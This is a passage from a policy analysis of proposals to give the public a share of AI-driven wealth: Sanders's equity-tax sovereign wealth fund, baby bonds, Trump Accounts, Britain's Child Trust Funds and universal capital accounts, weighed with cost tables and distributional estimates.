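Finding the cash would be harder. Nvidia pays about $24 billion a year in dividends, so the fund's half would be $12 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money and do not pay dividends. To cover a $350 billion payout from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year between them, because half would go to other shareholders. Nvidia's after-tax profit, at the rate of its latest quarter, is about $260 billion a year.

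Under the bill, no payment may "require the sale" of the fund's shares, and Sanders seems to intend the public stake to be permanent. The commission could use its votes to make companies pay larger dividends, though the companies might then invest less. Congress could instead borrow against the fund, which would add to the national debt. The commission could also choose to sell some shares, which the bill's wording does not clearly forbid. Selling 4% of the fund's holdings each year would put $280 billion of shares on the market annually, more than three times the size of Anthropic's record IPO, and would reduce the fund's stake in each company from 50% to about 33% after ten years.

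### Who would gain and who would lose

A tax paid in shares takes wealth from existing owners, some of whom are not rich. The next table assumes that American households bear the whole $7 trillion loss in proportion to their share of the stock gains in the second quarter of 2026, and that each household receives an equal claim on the fund.

| Wealth group | Loss on existing shares | Equal claim on the fund | Net change per household |
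|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $11.4 million | $51,000 | −$11.3 million |
| Next 0.9% | $1.4 million | $51,000 | −$1.3 million |
| Next 9% | $212,000 | $51,000 | −$161,000 |
| Next 40% | $19,600 | $51,000 | +$31,800 |
| Bottom 50% | $1,200 | $51,000 | +$50,200 |

Nine-tenths of households gain on net, and the average gain in the bottom half is nearly as large as that group's average net worth of $63,000. AI shares are probably more concentrated than other shares, and foreigners own some of them, so ordinary households would lose less than this estimate implies. But no household could sell its $51,000 claim or borrow against it, and the claim is worth that much only if future Congresses keep paying.

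If a fifth of the renter's $20,000 retirement fund were in the businesses covered, the fund would lose $2,000 once, and she would then receive $820 a year in a separate account.

### Is it legal?

A voluntary gift would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios, because the law that allowed the Intel deal does not cover AI companies. Trump also cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

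Sanders's bill would face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" other than an income tax among the states by population, which would make a tax on ownership unworkable. The bill therefore calls the tax an excise, a tax on an activity. The Supreme Court accepted a similar description in 1911, when it upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, but Congress had based that tax on companies' income. A tax equal to half of a company looks much more like a tax on property. In 2024, when the Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits in *Moore v. United States*, it said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth.

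Shareholders would also argue that the government was seizing their property without compensation. Courts have rarely accepted this argument against a tax, but few taxes have given the government votes and board seats. An annual tax on profits would be far safer legally.

DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that the state already owned or controlled, while AI companies belong to their investors. Supporters reply with the claim about collective knowledge, which is a moral argument for a public share but doesn't show that the share should be half.

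### Investment and relocation

In theory, a one-time tax on wealth that companies have already built does not discourage new investment, as long as investors believe it won't be repeated, because the owners can't undo what they have already spent. But the share tax in Sanders's bill would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to staff, since the company would have to give the Treasury the same number for free. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, criticises this provision, and a small calculation shows how strong its effect would be.

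Suppose a company is worth *E* after the initial tax, with the Treasury owning half. It wants to raise *I* by selling new shares to build a data centre that will be worth *V*. New investors must receive shares worth *I*, so the Treasury receives another *I*. The original private owners hold half of what remains, and they are no worse off only if

$$\frac{E+V-2I}{2}\ge\frac{E}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V\ge 2I$$

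A $10 billion data centre funded by selling shares would therefore have to be worth at least $20 billion. A project funded by borrowing or retained profits would face no such penalty, because the Treasury would share the cost as well as the gain. The provision would hurt companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling shares, much more than it would hurt Nvidia. AI businesses newly separated from their parent companies would be in a similar position to Anthropic and OpenAI, because Alphabet, for example, could no longer own Google's AI business or fund it from search advertising.

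The $200 million threshold creates a second problem. The owners of an AI company with $190 million in sales would lose half the value of their holdings if sales rose slightly above the threshold, so they would want the company to be worth twice as much before they let that happen. Venture funds would also pay less for young companies if they expected the tax later.

Sanders might accept some slowdown, since he argues in the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Someone who wants the revenue without the slowdown could drop the tax on new shares and let the public stake shrink as companies grow, or let the fund buy its part of each new issue at the market price.

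Analysts also told The Center Square, in an article carried by Columbia Gorge News, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work offshore. The bill would make it harder for companies to avoid its requirements by moving their legal home abroad. If an American AI company became part of a foreign one, US law would still treat the new company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained there. A company with substantial business in its new home country could be exempt. The rule also seems not to cover a start-up that moves before its sales reach $200 million, and it would not apply to rivals founded abroad.

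Once the public owns the shares, though, a company's relocation matters less than it does for ordinary taxes. Shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves (Trammell and Ho, 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*).

### One industry and its risks

Unlike Norway's fund, Sanders's would own only AI, chip and robot stocks, which tend to rise and fall together. If they fell by 53%, as stocks do in the crash scenario that Norway's managers test, the $820 payment would drop to about $390.

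The bill's supporters reply that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for the shares and could not end up owing money on them, but households that had come to rely on the payment would still lose more than half of it. If the government had borrowed to buy the shares, it would lose money too.

A better reply is that the concentration is useful because it insures people against lost wages, as Chen's model describes. If AI disappoints, the payments shrink, but most people still have their jobs. The insurance works badly if a crash in AI shares causes a recession, because payments and jobs would then fall together. OpenAI's proposed fund would hold diversified assets from across the economy, so its value would swing less, but it would offer less protection against a shift of income from wages to AI profits.

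### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company does, and it decides which models are too dangerous to release. DeHaven warns that such a government cannot neutrally regulate companies that it also buys from, taxes and investigates.

Voters would be more likely to notice a safety rule's effect on their payments if the public stake were large. If a rule lowered the value of the companies by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $70 billion, and each citizen's payment would fall by about $8 a year. A 50% stake would lose $700 billion, and each payment would fall by $82 a year, enough for voters to notice. The government already has a similar interest in the companies' profits through corporation tax. After Sanders's tax, it would have a claim on about 59 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's profit, up from 17 cents now.

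Governments can still regulate an industry strictly when they earn revenue from it. The blog Werd I/O points out that Britain collects large taxes on fossil fuels but still promoted electric cars, and that governments both tax and tightly control cigarettes. But it also notes that the Trump administration has become more supportive of Intel since taking a stake in the company.

Sanders would address the conflict by requiring the commission to put the public's interests ahead of profit. The commission's independence would depend partly on a rule that the president may remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, and the Supreme Court has weakened such protections in recent years. Other proposals would avoid the problem by using nonvoting shares.

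The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also objects that AI companies might stop competing if the same owner had directors at all of them, all with the same official goals. American law generally forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors for this reason. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The commission would have some reason not to coordinate them, since fair competition is also one of its goals, but the risk seems real. If weaker competition raised AI prices, consumers would lose part of what they gained in dividends.

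Supporters of public ownership also value the influence it brings, apart from any financial return. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. The essay *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, suggests that publicly built AI would be a better way to get companies to behave responsibly. Its example is Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions that is much more transparent than the leading commercial models but less capable. A public model could lower prices and set a standard, but it would not give the public a share of the profits of companies such as Nvidia.

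### Companies buying goodwill

*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's offer became public days after the company delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

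The offer would cost OpenAI about $43 billion, or 5% of its $852 billion valuation, while Sanders's tax would take $426 billion. If the offer made the tax ten percentage points less likely, the expected saving would roughly equal the cost of the offer.

Shares given for selfish reasons are still worth as much to the public. The risk is that the company gets something in return, such as looser rules or a rescue if it fails. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the terms into law, applying them to every large AI company and giving the shares to an independent holder. The Sanders bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, although Congress could still rescue one with other money. Voluntary gifts have a simpler weakness, because the companies choose how much to give and can stop.

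### What the public thinks

Schena, writing on 31 July 2026, reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to "transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund". He does not name the pollster. As he words it, the question does not mention that retirement accounts would lose money or that the government would control the companies, and support often falls when pollsters mention such drawbacks. But the question did describe a compulsory transfer of half the stock, the most radical current proposal, so public opposition does not seem to be what is stopping it in Congress.

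### Comparing the remedies if wages become small

The case for public ownership grows stronger if AI takes over most work. In their comparison for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Phil Trammell (whose argument with Dwarkesh Patel appeared earlier) and Anson Ho imagine a world in which machines can do nearly everything and wages are a small part of income. They ask what the government should do with its tax revenue, leaving aside how much it raises. They order the proposals mainly by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

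| Proposal | What people receive | Control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash from the government | Only through elections, taxes and regulation |
| Public services | Free health care, housing or food | Same as basic income, unless a state fund pays for them |
| State fund | Dividends or services from publicly owned shares | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Individual capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | Each person votes and collects dividends |
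| Individual capital with a "kill switch" | Their own machines | Each owner can shut the machines down |

Trammell and Ho offer the last of these as an extreme case to illustrate the principle, which they draw from strikes. Workers in the industrial age could stop production by refusing to work, which probably helped them win voting rights and welfare states. If robots did all the work, people living on a basic income would have no labor to withhold, and the rich might eventually stop supporting them.

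But the same authors think this worry may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little economic value, especially the old. Rich people keep paying taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who stops, and this arrangement could survive automation.

Even if capital is safer than a monthly payment, people could buy it with their basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might provide the capital itself. People might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, not just shareholders, from a few very powerful owners. And a large public fund could invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and could invest in private companies that would never deal with them.

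The last reason favours a state fund over individual accounts, and the Anthropic case supports it, since a fund could have bought in long before the IPO. The worry about political power favours individual accounts. Alaska's fund kept growing while lawmakers cut the dividend, so public ownership of the capital did not protect the payment. Taking shares from a named person would be politically harder than cutting a dividend. But people can sell their own shares too early, so the choice depends partly on whether one trusts future legislatures more than future account holders.

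## Baby bonds and capital accounts

Governments have begun opening investment accounts in people's own names, mostly for children. Whether these accounts narrow wealth gaps depends largely on who receives the biggest deposits and who can afford to add to them.

### The baby bond idea

A baby bond is an account that a government opens and funds for a child, who can use the money as an adult. Most current proposals draw on an article by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity, *Can 'Baby Bonds' Eliminate the Racial Wealth Gap in Putative Post-Racial America?* (2010). They proposed basing deposits on family wealth, with up to $50,000 or $60,000 for children in the poorest quarter of families. The government would guarantee a modest return until the child turned 18.

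Hamilton and Darity argue that gifts and inheritances explain more of the wealth gap between Black and White Americans than income, education or saving habits do. A young adult whose parents can pay for college or help with a first home starts building wealth years earlier than one who has to borrow. Their baby bond proposal bases each child's deposit on family wealth instead of race, so poor White children would also receive large accounts.

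About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If the average deposit were $25,000, the scheme would cost $90 billion a year, more than twice what a $1 trillion citizen fund would pay out at 4%.

Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, turned the idea into a bill in 2018 and has reintroduced it several times, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would give every child $1,000 at birth and then up to $2,000 a year, with smaller payments as family income rises. Booker's office estimated the balances at age 18, assuming a return of about 3% a year.

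| Family income, as a percentage of the poverty line | Yearly payment | Balance at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or less | $2,000 | $46,215 |
| 125% | $1,500 | $35,081 |
| 175% | $1,000 | $23,948 |
| 225% | $500 | $12,815 |
| 325% | $250 | $7,248 |
| 500% or more | none | $1,681 |

Suppose the renter in the earlier example has a child. Her income would be a little under three times the poverty line for a family of two, so the child would have roughly $10,000 at 18.

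Booker's test uses income because the tax authorities already know families' incomes but not their wealth. As a result, a founder who paid himself almost nothing while his shares rose could qualify for the largest payments. An income test also directs less money to Black families than a wealth test would, because they tend to have much less wealth than White families with the same income.

### Zewde's simulation

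Naomi Zewde estimated how far baby bonds would reduce the racial wealth gap in *Universal Baby Bonds Reduce Black-White Wealth Inequality, Progressively Raise Net Worth of All Young Adults* (2020). She used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968, to look up the early-childhood family wealth of people who were 18 to 25 in 2015. She then calculated what each person's deposit, from $200 for the richest to $50,000 for the poorest, would have grown to and added it to their actual wealth.

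| Median wealth of young adults | Without baby bonds | With baby bonds |
|---|---|---|
| White | $46,000 | $79,000 |
| Black | $2,900 | $58,000 |
| White median as a multiple of Black | 16 | 1.4 |

Advocates usually quote the fall in the White-to-Black ratio of median wealth from 16 to 1.4. In dollars, the gap shrinks by only about half, from $43,000 to $21,000, because White medians rise too. The ratio starts high because the Black median is close to zero, so any large payment makes it fall sharply.

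The simulation assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, but parents who knew that a child had $50,000 coming might save less. It also leaves out the taxes that would pay for the deposits, and it measures wealth when the accounts are full. Ten years later, some owners would have a house or a degree and others would have spent the money.

Zewde's test uses family wealth, as Hamilton and Darity proposed, so her result does not apply to Booker's bill, which would probably narrow the gap less. Darity has since argued that policy should target the gap in average wealth, which baby bonds would barely affect. That gap is far larger than the gap in median wealth because rich White families own so much.

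### Trump Accounts

In July 2025 Congress created a different kind of account, the Trump account. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 who is a US citizen with a Social Security number, whatever the family's income. Older children can have an account but get no federal money. Families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year, and an employer can supply up to $2,500 of that, according to the benefits publication PLANSPONSOR.

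Trump Accounts invest in index funds of mainly American companies, with fees capped at 0.1% a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Proposes First Operational Rules for 'Trump Accounts'*. Owners generally can't withdraw anything until the year they turn 18. After that, the account works much like an ordinary retirement account, so withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur income tax and a 10% penalty, with exceptions for college costs and part of a first home.

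Parents at first had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts, and few did. By September 2026 the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million forms, while roughly 73.4 million children were eligible (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). On 30 September it issued a rule allowing it to create accounts automatically (CBS News, 2026, *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids*). A day later it announced that it had created more than 60 million.

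But a child with an automatic account does not get the $1,000 until a parent claims the account through an app, which involves proving their identity and their relationship to the child. Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts in the first week, according to *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (Paudel, 2026). By early December, about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation quoted in *Millions Aren't Claiming Their Kids' Trump Accounts* (Political Wire, 2026).

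Many parents haven't heard of the accounts. EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports a September survey in which 65% of parents whose children qualified for the $1,000 knew about the accounts. It also cites Maine's older Alfond Grant, which enrolled only about 40% of newborns when parents had to opt in, although the money was free.

The White House announced that the accounts held more than $9 billion in total by 1 December. More than 27 million accounts held money, with an average balance of about $330. Most of the money came from private donors, chiefly Michael and Susan Dell of the computer company Dell, who pledged $250 to each of up to 25 million children aged 10 or under in areas where the median household income is below $150,000.

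Nine billion dollars is about 0.01% of the stock that American households own. Even if all 70 million accounts held $1,000 each, the total would be only 0.1%. The accounts could still greatly increase the stock market participation rate, since a family whose child has $250 in an index fund might count as owning stock.

### How a flat deposit can widen gaps

Like Alaska's dividend, an equal deposit helps poorer families more in relative terms, but the top-ups can reverse that. If a family adds *c* at the end of each year and the fund earns a yearly return *r* after inflation, the balance after 18 years is

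$$1{,}000\,(1+r)^{18}+c\,\frac{(1+r)^{18}-1}{r}$$

At a 5% return the $1,000 becomes about $2,400, and every extra dollar a year adds $28.

| Added each year | Balance at 18, in today's money |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,400 |
| $86 | $4,800 |
| $1,000 | $30,500 |
| $2,500, the most an employer can give | $72,700 |
| $5,000 | $143,100 |

A family that can spare $7 a month can add as much to its child's account as the government does. The founder in the earlier example could pay in the full $5,000 a year out of his salary, and his child would have 59 times as much as a child whose parents added nothing. The renter could in theory contribute about half as much as the founder by putting in her $200 a month, but then she would save nothing for her own retirement.

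Booker's bill would reverse the order. At the same 5% return, a child who grew up in poverty would have about $57,000 and the founder's child $2,400.

Still, the accounts may widen the wealth gap less than the table suggests. A rich family that moves $5,000 into one of these accounts from another investment account gains only the tax treatment, which is not especially generous because the owner eventually pays ordinary income tax on the growth. Many rich families already use college savings plans, where growth is tax-free if it pays for education. The accounts widen gaps mainly if they prompt richer parents to save more, or if employers' contributions go mostly to the children of well-paid staff.

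Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the same objection by pointing to the Dells, who he said were "not contributing to the top 20%" (6abc, 2026, *Trump touts Trump Accounts for children as 'transformative'*). But the Dells' $250 would grow to only about $600 by the time a newborn turned 18, and a family could match that by adding $21 a year. Bessent also pointed out that 86% of participants come from families earning under $200,000 (Gore, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). Most American families earn less than that, so the figure shows little about whether poorer parents were signing up.

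The official projections obscure the difference between the deposit and the top-ups. Tronco reports that the government's online calculator shows a $1,000 deposit with no top-ups growing to $243,000 by age 55. That figure requires annual returns above 10% and ignores inflation. At 5% a year after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $14,600 in today's money.

### Connecticut

Connecticut runs the first statewide baby bond programme in the United States. The state invests $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 15,000 children a year qualify, and their parents do not have to apply. Families cannot add money, so better-off families cannot build larger accounts for their children.

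Owners can claim the money between 18 and 30 if they live in Connecticut and complete a personal finance course. They may spend it on education, a home or business in the state, or retirement savings. The state expects each account to be worth $11,000 to $24,000, depending on when the owner claims it. Those figures match a 7% annual return before inflation. At 5% after inflation, $3,200 grows to about $7,700 by age 18 and $13,800 by age 30.

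Legislators approved the programme in 2021 but delayed the money for two years because the governor, Ned Lamont, objected to borrowing for it. The oldest children are now three and no one will receive a payment before 2041, so there is no evidence yet on how the money affects their adult lives.

### The Oklahoma experiment

The best evidence on how children's accounts affect families comes from the SEED for Oklahoma Kids experiment. Researchers led by Michael Sherraden of Washington University in St. Louis used birth records to sample babies born in Oklahoma in 2007, then randomly assigned about 2,700 families to two equal groups. One group automatically received a college savings account with $1,000 in it. Mothers in that group also got $100 if they opened a second account, and those with low or moderate incomes could have their savings matched for a few years. The other group got nothing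 but could still open the state's ordinary college accounts.

Nearly every child in the treatment group had an account, because almost no parents refused one. Only about one in six mothers opened an account of their own, even with the $100, compared with roughly 2% in the control group. In the first few years, the average treated family put in only tens of dollars more than the average control family. The mothers who opened accounts and saved tended to be better educated and better off.

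Those results suggest that an automatic deposit reaches everybody and that incentives to save mostly reach people who can already save. Trump Accounts combine a deposit with incentives to save, but parents have to claim the deposit.

Mothers in the treatment group also reported slightly fewer social and emotional difficulties in their children at age four, with larger differences among poorer families, and they kept higher hopes for their children's education. These findings rely on reports from mothers who knew which group they were in. If the effects are real, a few hundred dollars a year later in childhood might be a poor substitute for money at birth, because an account may change how parents think about a child's future long before anyone spends the money.

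### Britain's Child Trust Funds

Britain gave every child born between September 2002 and January 2011 a voucher for £250, or £500 for children in poorer families, to invest in an account until the age of 18. If the parents did not use the voucher within a year, the tax authority opened an account for the child. It did so for more than a quarter of the children.

A new coalition government stopped paying into Britain's Child Trust Funds as part of its spending cuts, saving about £500 million a year, before any child could withdraw the money. The first accounts matured in September 2020. Berggruen and Gardels report in *Universal Basic Capital* that by April 2023 the 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion, of which the government had contributed £2 billion. They call the scheme a clear success in encouraging saving, but these figures don't establish that, because the state opened many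 of the accounts itself, some of the other £7 billion is investment growth, and parents who added money might have saved it elsewhere.

In September 2024 the tax authority said that 671,000 people aged 18 to 22 had yet to claim accounts worth £2,212 on average, or about £1.5 billion in total. Some didn't know the account existed, and others had lost track of which company held it. Families that never used the voucher tended to be poorer and were the most likely not to know about the account.

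High fees also reduced the value of the accounts. Providers could charge up to 1.5% a year, and at that rate £250 earning 5% before fees would grow to £464 over 18 years instead of £602. The 0.1% cap on Trump Accounts avoids most of this cost. However, the American scheme does less for children whose parents don't act. A British child whose parents ignored the voucher still had money invested from infancy, while an American child gets no federal deposit unless someone claims it. If the renter claimed her child's $1,000 when the child was ten, it would grow to only about $1,480 by age 18 at 5% a year.

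### Accounts for adults

Children's accounts do not help people who are already working, and several proposals would extend ownership to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested universal capital accounts, through which everyone would own some capital. So far, Anthropic has instead committed to putting 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, which it announced in October 2026. But the company owns the fund and its leaders can decide how to use the money, according to Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*. At the IPO price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion, or about $220 per American.

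Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, call their proposal universal basic capital. A basic income hands out money after companies have earned it, while basic capital would give people shares in advance so that the returns reach them directly. One version appears in Gardels, *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. Listed companies above a certain size would hand over 2% of their value in shares each year. Every adult who votes in elections would have an account that tracks the whole stock market and could not touch it for at least 20 years. (Federal law forbids paying people to vote in federal elections, so Congress would have to change that too.)

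Suppose the levy covered companies worth $50 trillion. It would raise $1 trillion a year, or about $3,700 for each of 268 million adults. Like Altman's levy, it would lower all shareholders' returns, here by about two percentage points. If that left a return of 3% after inflation and the yearly deposit stayed the same, each adult would have about $100,000 after 20 years. In the first year, the renter would lose about $400 on her $20,000 retirement account and gain $3,700. Households in the top 0.1%, which own an average of $118 million in stock, would lose an average of about $2.4 million.

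Gardels also suggests a 1% yearly levy on the largest technology companies to keep funding children's accounts after 2028. The six biggest American technology companies are worth over $20 trillion, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, so the levy would raise about $200 billion a year, far more than the present scheme needs. That is about $55,000 for each baby born in America that year, roughly the largest deposit that Hamilton and Darity proposed.

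Berggruen and Gardels see a model in Australia, where employers must pay into an investment account for each worker. The contribution is now 12% of pay, and the accounts hold about A$4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But a worker who loses her job to AI also stops receiving contributions. Workers also probably pay for most of the scheme themselves. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated in 2020 that about 80% of each rise in the required contribution came out of wages.

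The CSIS plan that Navin Girishankar calls an AI Homestead is named after the 1862 law under which the government gave away 270 million acres of public land. It would give workers training vouchers and give people rights over the value of their data, but it contains no investment account. Businesses that receive federal support and rely heavily on AI would have to give their workers shares, and companies that build large data centres would have to set aside some computing power for local schools and entrepreneurs at a low price.

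The plan suits people who want to start a business or learn a trade, and it might raise the renter's pay if training helped her move to a better job. It offers little to people too old or ill to do these things. Girishankar also doesn't estimate what the data rights would be worth to each person, so they are hard to compare with a $1,000 deposit.

Delilah Rothenberg, who runs the non-profit Predistribution Initiative and wrote the ImpactAlpha article, objects to Berggruen-style funds because households would not hold the assets directly or have a say in running the companies. She would rather give shares to the workers affected by a technology. In her example, operators of driverless taxis would pay 15% of fares into a trust governed by the drivers they replace. The trust would pay part of the money to the drivers immediately as income and put the rest into shares in the taxi companies and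 a wider mix of investments.

### Limits on selling

People who receive shares can sell them, and those who most need money tend to sell first. This happened quickly in Russia, where in 1992 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, and families who needed cash sold their vouchers to street dealers, at prices that ranged from about $4 to $20 over the next two years. Company managers and investors bought vouchers in bulk and gained control of large businesses very cheaply.

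Resale was only one reason ownership became so concentrated. Managers and workers also received shares on special terms, and in 1995 the government passed some of the most valuable oil and metals companies to a few bankers in a separate deal. Holding on does not guarantee a good result either. In Czechoslovakia, most participants in a similar scheme entrusted their vouchers to investment funds, some of which had promised tenfold returns. Several fund managers then moved the assets into their own companies.

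A ban on sales can work for a long time if owners still receive an income. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Indigenous peoples partly by giving them shares in new regional and village corporations, which they could not sell for 20 years. In 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Shareholders collect dividends and can pass their shares on to their children, and outside investors cannot take control while the ban remains.

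But a lock has costs for people in debt. If the renter had $9,000 in a locked account earning 7.5% before inflation, cashing it in to pay off her 12% debt would leave her $405 a year better off.

Trump Accounts now limit selling more strictly than most such accounts. Under the September rules, donors can give shares in a single listed company. Families cannot refuse the shares and generally cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first (Almazora, 2026, *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*). The Treasury's reason is that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation".

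*Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and SpaceX have promised two SpaceX shares to every active account. The two shares would be worth $292 at October's price of $146. A child who also had the Dells' $250 would hold more than half of the account in one company until the holding period ended. Donors also benefit. Brady notes that they can deduct the full value of the shares from their taxable income without paying tax on the gain, and the holding period prevents millions of families from selling at once and pushing down the price.

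Nearly a million parents claimed accounts in the five days before 1 December, around the time of the SpaceX promise. Free shares in a famous company may attract more parents than the same value in an index fund, which would help because the scheme's main problem is that people ignore it.

### Accounts that pay out in the 2040s

A child born in 2026 can open a Trump Account now but can't use the money until 2044. AI could change the parents' pay much sooner, and they can't spend the account's money or borrow against it. A 5% fall in pay over ten years would cost the average household in the bottom half about $25,000, while the deposit is worth $1,000 today, however much it grows.

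One advantage of the long wait is that the account buys shares before most of AI's effect on profits has arrived. If AI doubled the yearly return on shares from 5% to 10% after inflation for 18 years, the $1,000 would become about $5,600 instead of $2,400. That would help an 18-year-old but would not replace even two months of the renter's pay. A $50,000 baby bond would seriously protect people against lower wages, but only those who are now infants.

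Congress could shorten the wait by giving deposits to adults and unlocking them when someone loses a job. Giving every adult $10,000 would cost about $2.7 trillion, and each deposit would cover ten weeks of the renter's take-home pay. If a tenth of adults lost their jobs, insurance with the same $2.7 trillion budget would pay each of them $100,000.

The CSIS plan includes insurance of this kind for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Officials would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, which is difficult when a company cuts staff for several reasons. A worker who kept her job but whose pay fell by a tenth would probably get nothing.
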